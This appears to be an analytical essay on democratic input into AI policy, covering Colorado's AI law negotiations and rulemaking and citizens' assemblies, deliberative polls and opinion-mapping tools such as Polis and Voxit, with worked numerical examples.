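Businesses won the dispute over the duty of care, but it is hard to tell how much bargaining contributed. The working group delivered its framework before xAI sued, so the suit could not have influenced the framework, though it may explain why a bill appeared so quickly in May after nothing had happened in April. The threat of federal preemption predated the lawsuit and could have affected both the framework and the bill.

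The task force had listed the law's start date among the firm disagreements, and the legislature settled it by vote. Legislators postponed the date in August 2025 without agreeing on what the law should say, and postponed it again when they replaced the law. Between those votes, the lawsuit also delayed enforcement by leading the attorney general to promise not to enforce the law.

The legislature left the dispute over "substantial factor" to the attorney general. The 2026 law covers software that "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The attorney general may decide by rule how to apply this definition, and must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. Before adopting rules, he must consult consumer advocates, developers, deployers and regulators and hold a public hearing. The attorney general's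 *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists an informal comment period that ended in July, a first draft in August and formal comments until at least 26 October.

The same two camps have resumed the argument. Suppose software scores a job applicant 35 out of 100, and a recruiter sees the score and rejects her. Under the October draft, the attorney general would presume that the score materially influenced the decision, because the recruiter reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer could rebut this presumption by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant.

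Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter and a good program will often agree. Crenshaw also asked for twelve more months to comply and opposed having to name every source of personal data. The privacy group EPIC told the same hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

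The Chamber is right that agreement between a recruiter and a program proves little. But the applicant cannot find out how the recruiter reached the decision, and the employer can record it. Asking the employer for that evidence is therefore reasonable, as long as a short note made at the time is enough.

### Who could block and who could wait

What each side in a negotiation will accept depends on what happens if the talks fail. In early 2025 this favoured consumer groups. They could refuse the changes businesses needed, and the 2024 law would then take effect as written.

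But consumer groups could not make the law take effect by themselves. The governor could veto a bill or call a special session, legislators could move the effective date, xAI could go to court, and the attorney general could decline to enforce the law. Because only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, his promise in April not to do so effectively suspended it.

An invented example shows how this changes a bargain. Suppose a consumer group values the old law in force at 10 points, a weaker replacement at 6 and no law at 0. It should refuse the replacement if it thinks the old law has more than a 60% chance of taking effect. If the old law would cost companies 10 points and the replacement 4, they should accept the replacement when they think that chance is above 40%. Both sides will agree only when they think the chance is between 40% and 60%. If each delay lowers that chance,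 consumer groups become more willing to settle and companies can ask for more.

This fits the events in Colorado but does not prove that consumer groups settled for this reason. Legislators may have passed the new law by wide margins in May 2026 because they thought it was better, or because they thought it was the best law they could still get. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the law as the result of several years of negotiation between people who wanted more regulation and people who feared its cost.

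The delay itself favoured businesses that sell or use the software. They avoid compliance costs for eleven months, from February 2026 to January 2027, while applicants and borrowers go without the new protections. Some businesses also lost, especially those that had prepared for duties that no longer exist. They may also have too little time to prepare for the new ones, since the final rules were expected only shortly before January. Weiser's department responded to requests for more time by saying that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that this statement does not bind anyone, which should worry companies that want certainty. The department's approach should also concern consumer groups, because an employer that breaks the rules through carelessness may face no penalty.

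Some of the delay was useful. The 2024 bill had gone through the legislature in four weeks, and the later negotiations produced answers to questions such as how to divide liability. The 2026 law voids contracts that make an employer cover a software supplier's liability for discrimination, or the reverse. But legislators could have started with the duties that both sides accepted, such as telling people when AI helps to decide their case, and kept negotiating the rest. By postponing everything, they let businesses benefit from waiting even where little was left in dispute.

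The legislature gave the attorney general $46,190 for the first year of the new law, enough to fund two fifths of a full-time position. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how often it has let companies correct a violation instead.

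## Deliberation by randomly chosen citizens

Organised groups did most of the talking in Colorado's negotiation, although the law mainly concerned job applicants, borrowers and tenants, most of whom don't belong to such a group. A mini-public can include some of these people because its organisers choose members by lot, not as representatives of an employer or a cause.

### From the lottery to the final vote

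The organisers write to a large random sample of the population. They then choose members from the people who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and sometimes political views. Members receive a briefing that should give the best arguments on each side. They discuss it in small groups, where shy people are more likely to speak than in a full hall. Members also agree on questions for experts to answer in front of everyone. At the end they vote or fill in a survey.

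In a deliberative poll, participants answer the same questions before and after discussion and do not have to agree. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how language models influence users' views, describes the version developed at Stanford University, whose Deliberative Democracy Lab has held more than 150 such polls. The organisers write a list of proposals, and small, randomly formed groups discuss them a few at a time. In a citizens' assembly, members write the proposals themselves, usually over several days, and vote on the final wording. A poll is therefore better at measuring how discussion changes people's opinions, while an assembly can produce an idea that no official had thought of.

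To measure that change, the organisers of a deliberative poll also survey a control group, whose members do not take part in the discussion. If support for yearly checks on hiring software rises from 60% to 72% among the participants and from 60% to 64% in the control group, the organisers can attribute 8 percentage points of the participants' rise to the discussion. This is the difference-in-differences method that economists used to study the GDPR. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a poll about chatbots that Stanford ran with Meta.

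### The Stanford poll on Colorado's law

In October 2025, two months after Colorado's legislators postponed their AI law for the first time, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked members of the public about the law's contents. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, and the lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop and use decision-making software.

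Businesses and consumer groups in Colorado had failed to agree on those responsibilities. A deliberative poll could show legislators, as the negotiation could not, whether people outside both groups still want companies to carry out impact assessments after hearing what the assessments cost. A result showing no change would also be useful. If three quarters of participants supported the duty both before and after hearing the companies' objections, legislators could no longer attribute that support to not knowing the cost.

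The lab's summary leaves the results to a separate report, but the sample sizes indicate how large a change had to be for the poll to detect it. Suppose three in ten people in every group answer a question differently the second time, some moving towards the proposal and others away from it. Chance alone could then easily produce a difference of 10 points between the national participants and their control group, and of 20 points between the two Colorado groups. The 8-point effect in the hiring software example would be too small to distinguish from chance in either sample. The poll could detect only a very large change of opinion among Coloradans, even though they were the people the law would govern.

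This kind of poll also has difficulty measuring trade-offs. Participants can support a duty to check for discrimination and, a few questions later, support keeping costs low for small businesses. Both answers may be sincere, but a legislator who has to choose between them doesn't know which one participants would give up. It would help to ask whether they would keep the duty if it delayed useful software by six months, and then by a year.

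In December 2025 the lab co-hosted a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI. Two members of Congress took part, according to the Hoover Institution, which also co-hosted. One was Jay Obernolte, who six months later proposed freezing state laws on AI development. The lab therefore had access to legislators, but that is weak evidence that the public's answers influenced them. Colorado's legislators replaced the law in May 2026 and dropped the impact assessments.

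### Forty citizens in Lausanne

A citizens' assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. The AI Center of EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in unusual detail who came and how they worked.

The organisers posted invitations to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. 734 people answered the accompanying survey, and 177 of them were willing to give up four days. The organisers then selected participants from these volunteers at random, giving people from under-represented groups a better chance of selection, and invited replacements when someone dropped out.

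| Share of each group | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Assembly (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| From the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The draw corrected the surplus of graduates among the volunteers and part of the shortage of right-wing members. It could not correct for anything the organisers had not asked about, such as whether a volunteer's job allowed four free days. The members were also keen voters, so the assembly probably had too few people with no interest in politics.

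On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at EPFL, and questioned two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the association CH++, then voted on which problems mattered most. On the third day, they reduced eight groups of problems to five and wrote objectives for each. On the last day, they drafted proposals, voted on them, and corrected the wording as it was displayed on a large screen.

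The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, long-term funding for AI research, a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. Members also wanted an independent body to audit AI providers and users for ethical practice, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They supported innovation, meaning research, and wanted restraint in how companies use AI.

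However, the members did not say where the research money should come from or how high the tax should be, and the rate would determine how many useful systems the tax kept off the market. These omissions are understandable after four days, but they leave officials to decide the hardest part of the trade-off.

Of the survey's 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the assembly's 20 proposals deals directly with that danger, although in their opening message the members call for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. The members may have thought other problems were more urgent, or more suitable for Switzerland to solve.

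### Polls with the AI companies

Companies can also hold mini-publics and act on the results without waiting for a parliament. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an online deliberative poll about AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists six participating companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft.

Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

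The finding about approval is probably the most useful one for companies. A bank's agent that asks before sending money is slower than one that does not, but more people may be willing to use it. In this case a safeguard could increase adoption, as British ministers argued in 2023. However, the finding is about what people say they would accept, and they may feel differently once an agent asks for their approval many times a day.

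The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported that it held a separate forum with Meta that month on AI wearables, which include the smart glasses Meta sells. The lab has also announced a second industry forum on agents for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope.

### How software maps opinion

Mini-publics are small because meetings are expensive, but Polis, an open-source program, lets thousands of people take part by voting on short statements. Participants can agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own statements for others to vote on. The program looks for groups of people who vote alike, then statements that all the groups support.

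Suppose six people vote on three statements about AI:

| Voter | Powerful models should need a licence | Companies should publish their safety tests | Rules should wait for proof of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Ben | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Chloe | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Dan | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Eva | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Finn | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

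A simple way to group the voters is to count the statements on which each pair disagrees. Ana and Ben disagree on none, Ana and Chloe on one, and Ana and Eva on two. Any two voters among Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan disagree on at most one statement, as do Eva and Finn. Each of those four disagrees with Eva and with Finn on at least two, so the program would put the four in one group and Eva and Finn in the other. With thousands of voters, Polis first compresses the table into a map that places people who vote alike close together, and then looks for clusters.

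Licensing and publication each have four supporters out of six, so a simple count would rank them equally. Polis instead estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplies these estimates. It adds one to the number who agree and two to the number who voted, to avoid treating two people's votes as certain evidence about everyone like them.

| Statement | First group | Second group | Product |
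|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests | (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.67 | (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Require a licence | (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.83 | (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Wait for proof | (0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.17 | (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.75 | 0.13 |

Publication now comes first because it has some support in both groups. Multiplication gives a small group much more influence than a simple count does, since a statement that one group rejects scores low however popular it is elsewhere. This helps to find a rule that most people can live with, but it is a poor way to decide whether a minority is right to object, and it can give a good proposal a low score because a few people with a lot to lose all vote against it.

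### Two groups of Finns

Finland tried a similar program, Voxit, in September 2025. The innovation fund Sitra and the consultancy Reaktor asked the public how far the state should use AI in its services. Sitra's *What do you think about AI, Finland?* (2026) reports that 6,429 people cast 352,929 votes on 194 statements, about 28% of the possible votes. More than a thousand people voted only once. Sitra invited people by letter, advertising and social media but did not choose them by lot, so the participants were not a representative sample of Finns.

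Voxit placed 4,667 people in two groups. About 19% of them were "AI-positive" and 81% "AI-cautious". In the table below, the last column multiplies the two groups' support, as in the example with six voters:

| Statement | AI-positive | AI-cautious | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human must review AI's part in a decision and take responsibility for it | 88% | 91% | 0.80 |
| Public bodies must understand their AI systems and process all data in the EU | 83% | 82% | 0.68 |
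| No AI tools in public services without a thorough assessment of benefits and risks | 69% | 95% | 0.66 |
| AI may help assess the need for health care if a human makes the final decision | 89% | 52% | 0.46 |
| AI must not make decisions that affect livelihood, legal protection or health | 45% | 90% | 0.41 |
| I would give a public AI my personal data if that made services easier to reach | 69% | 9% | 0.06 |

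Weighted by group size, the statements about EU data processing and about banning AI from important decisions both have roughly 82% support. Both groups accept the statement about data processing, but fewer than half of the AI-positive group accept the ban. A minister who saw only the 82% figure would think the two statements equally safe to adopt.

The statement about assessment comes closest to a choice between innovation and safety, and most people in both groups chose assessment. But they did not have to say how long the assessment could take. Somebody who agrees with a one-month check may object strongly to a one-year check, and the calculation about cancer screening suggests they should. Statements that win support everywhere often require nobody to give anything up. The most popular statement in Finland, with 97% agreement, was that schools and others should teach under-18s to search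 for information without AI as well.

The groups depend on the method used to sort respondents. An analyst who sorted the same data by another method classed 38% of respondents as optimists, 24% as critical adopters and 38% as sceptics. Sitra's explanation is that the cautious group split in two, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the optimist group is about twice the size of Voxit's AI-positive group. Sitra warns that borderline people could fall on either side, and politicians who quote the size of such a group should probably give the same warning.

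Voting on statements isn't deliberation, because nobody has to read a briefing or answer an objection. Participants in Finland said repeatedly that they didn't know how public services already used AI, which they could have learned from a briefing.

### How much forty people can represent

Critics object that mini-publics are too small to speak for a country. An assembly of 40 is a reasonable guide to public opinion when one side has a clear majority, but it is a bad way to settle close questions. If 55% of the public favours a rule, a random group of 40 will produce a majority against it about one time in five. If 65% favours it, that will happen less than one time in 50.

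Small groups are also likely to miss people who bear an unusual burden. If illustrators and their families made up 2% of the population, almost half of all 40-person assemblies would include none of them. The organisers could invite some as witnesses, but they would first have to know to invite them. An open call is better at revealing this kind of burden.

Defenders reply that a mini-public is meant to show what people would think if they had time to learn, which even a very large ordinary survey cannot show. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) argues that views formed this way are less likely to change quickly. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites research on face-to-face meetings in which moderated discussion among people with different views appeared to reduce polarisation, even on highly contested subjects. Discussion can also make a voting cycle less likely.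 These are good reasons to hold an assembly before drafting a law, but an assembly of 40 people is not a substitute for an election.

One possible answer is to let software deliberate on people's behalf. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that each argued for one person's views on AI policy. Most of the 746 people in the study preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. For example, if satisfaction were 50 out of 100 with the single model and 70 with direct participation, it would be about 64 with the agents.

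But agents had more influence when instructed to be wordier or less cooperative. A company that knew how to write such instructions could gain the advantage that lobbyists have in other consultations. Prabhu recommends using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, which seems right while this weakness remains.

### Who sets the question

The EPFL assembly asked for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as its first example of where the money should go. EPFL had organised the assembly and supplied its main speaker. There is no sign that anyone planned this, and people who spend four days at a university may come to value its work. In the survey, 57% of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Still, a speaker from a company or a trade union might have suggested other uses for the money.

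In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. This is reassuring about bias they could notice, such as a speaker mocking an opponent, but it is little evidence about whether they missed important arguments. Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, but without a control group, it is impossible to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the lectures or outside events.

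Organisers of opinion maps have similar power. Sitra published 171 of the more than 560 statements that Finns proposed. It removed many that duplicated others, and many about AI's effects on society because it wanted to keep to public services. Any large exercise needs limits like these, but people who thought the wider effects mattered most had less to vote on.

The problem is more acute in the company forums because the companies sell the products under discussion. Stanford says its lab led the 2025 forum on agents, while Meta writes that "we conducted" it. The guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where they saw the most value in them. Participants could say that companies should not yet sell agents able to spend money, but the questions steered them towards the uses and benefits of agents.

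The organisers' main safeguard was to have academics and non-profit groups check the briefing for balance and accuracy. One of these groups, the Collective Intelligence Project, was also a collaborator. It wrote in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that its survey of more than a thousand people was informing the forum. The group knew the subject well, and its survey found people cautious about independent AI, so its involvement hardly favoured the industry. A reviewer with no part in the project would still have been more convincing.

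In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, defends working with companies. She says the alternative is for a few employees to go on deciding behind closed doors how AI behaves. This is a strong reply to anyone who would rather companies consulted nobody, but it doesn't show that the forums change what companies do. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, and in its account, Meta names no product that it altered. A company could provide much better evidence by publishing a list of its open design decisions before a forum and reporting afterwards what it had decided and why.

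### When officials have to answer

No authority had promised to act on the Swiss proposals, which the organisers call a "working basis" for later debate. Nor had any promised to act on the results of a pilot forum in Utah, where 40 people spent two days on AI policy in September 2026. KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) reports that they agreed on ten recommendations, which the organisers planned to take to elected officials. The recommendation with 95% support was an online hub listing AI policies, proposed projects and votes. It is a sensible idea, but a legislature could adopt it without deciding anything about safety.

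Snohomish County, in Washington State, made a firmer arrangement with the randomly selected residents who met over three weekends in spring 2026 to advise it on its own use of AI. Before the meetings began, The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* reported that the county council was expected to say which proposals it would carry out, which it would not, and why. Outside specialists were to evaluate the process. The council could still reject proposals, but having to give reasons makes it harder to praise the assembly and then ignore its advice.

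Members of Snohomish County's assembly approved 35 of more than 50 draft recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reported in July that councillors would consider making the recommendations law. New America counts 40 members and KNKX counts 29, so the assembly's size is uncertain. If the difference is because eleven people dropped out, the county should find out why, since those who stayed may have had more free time or more interest in AI.

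Elsewhere, governments have acted on what a mini-public recommended. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament called a referendum, and in May 2018 two thirds of voters agreed to repeal the ban. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly of 447 citizens on fraudulent content made with AI, and that July parliament passed a law requiring online platforms to verify their advertisers. Both governments already had reasons to act, so the assemblies may have affected the content and timing of the changes more than the decision to make them. But in both cases, the official body that consulted the assembly had the power to act on its answer.

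People also seem willing to accept what such bodies decide. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, reached that conclusion from three American cases, but raised concerns about how representative and accountable the bodies were. Accountability is the harder problem to fix because assembly members leave once their work is done, so voters cannot remove them for a bad decision as they could a legislator.

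### A world assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal would let randomly chosen people help decide how fast frontier AI should develop. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argued for it after the chief executives called for pacing in September 2026. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues that laboratories and governments would prefer to slow down together, but none will start because each fears the others will race ahead.

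Suppose two countries each gain 4 points if both slow AI development. A country that races gets 3 points whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each country should slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. With enough trust, both can slow down without a world government forcing them. Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires inspection and a witness whom every side believes. They doubt that evaluators chosen by the laboratories can reassure a rival government, and propose a citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and states.

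The argument depends on a country gaining only 3 points if it races while the other slows down. If it gained 5, it would be better off racing however much it trusted the other, and an honest witness would only help it decide when to start. Some American officials talk as if 5 were the true figure. An assembly might still persuade them that a race is more dangerous than they think, but so might a scientific panel. The members also couldn't detect a hidden training run through deliberation, so they would depend on inspectors, whom Beijing and Washington would have to admit. China would also have to let its citizens take part without telling them what to say.

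*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a more modest role for a national assembly, in which citizens set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and later review whether they acted legitimately. Before the American government withdrew Anthropic's two models in June 2026, for instance, an assembly could have considered how serious a danger should be before officials cut off every customer, and how soon officials should publish their reasons. Its members would not have needed to understand the models' flaws to answer either question.
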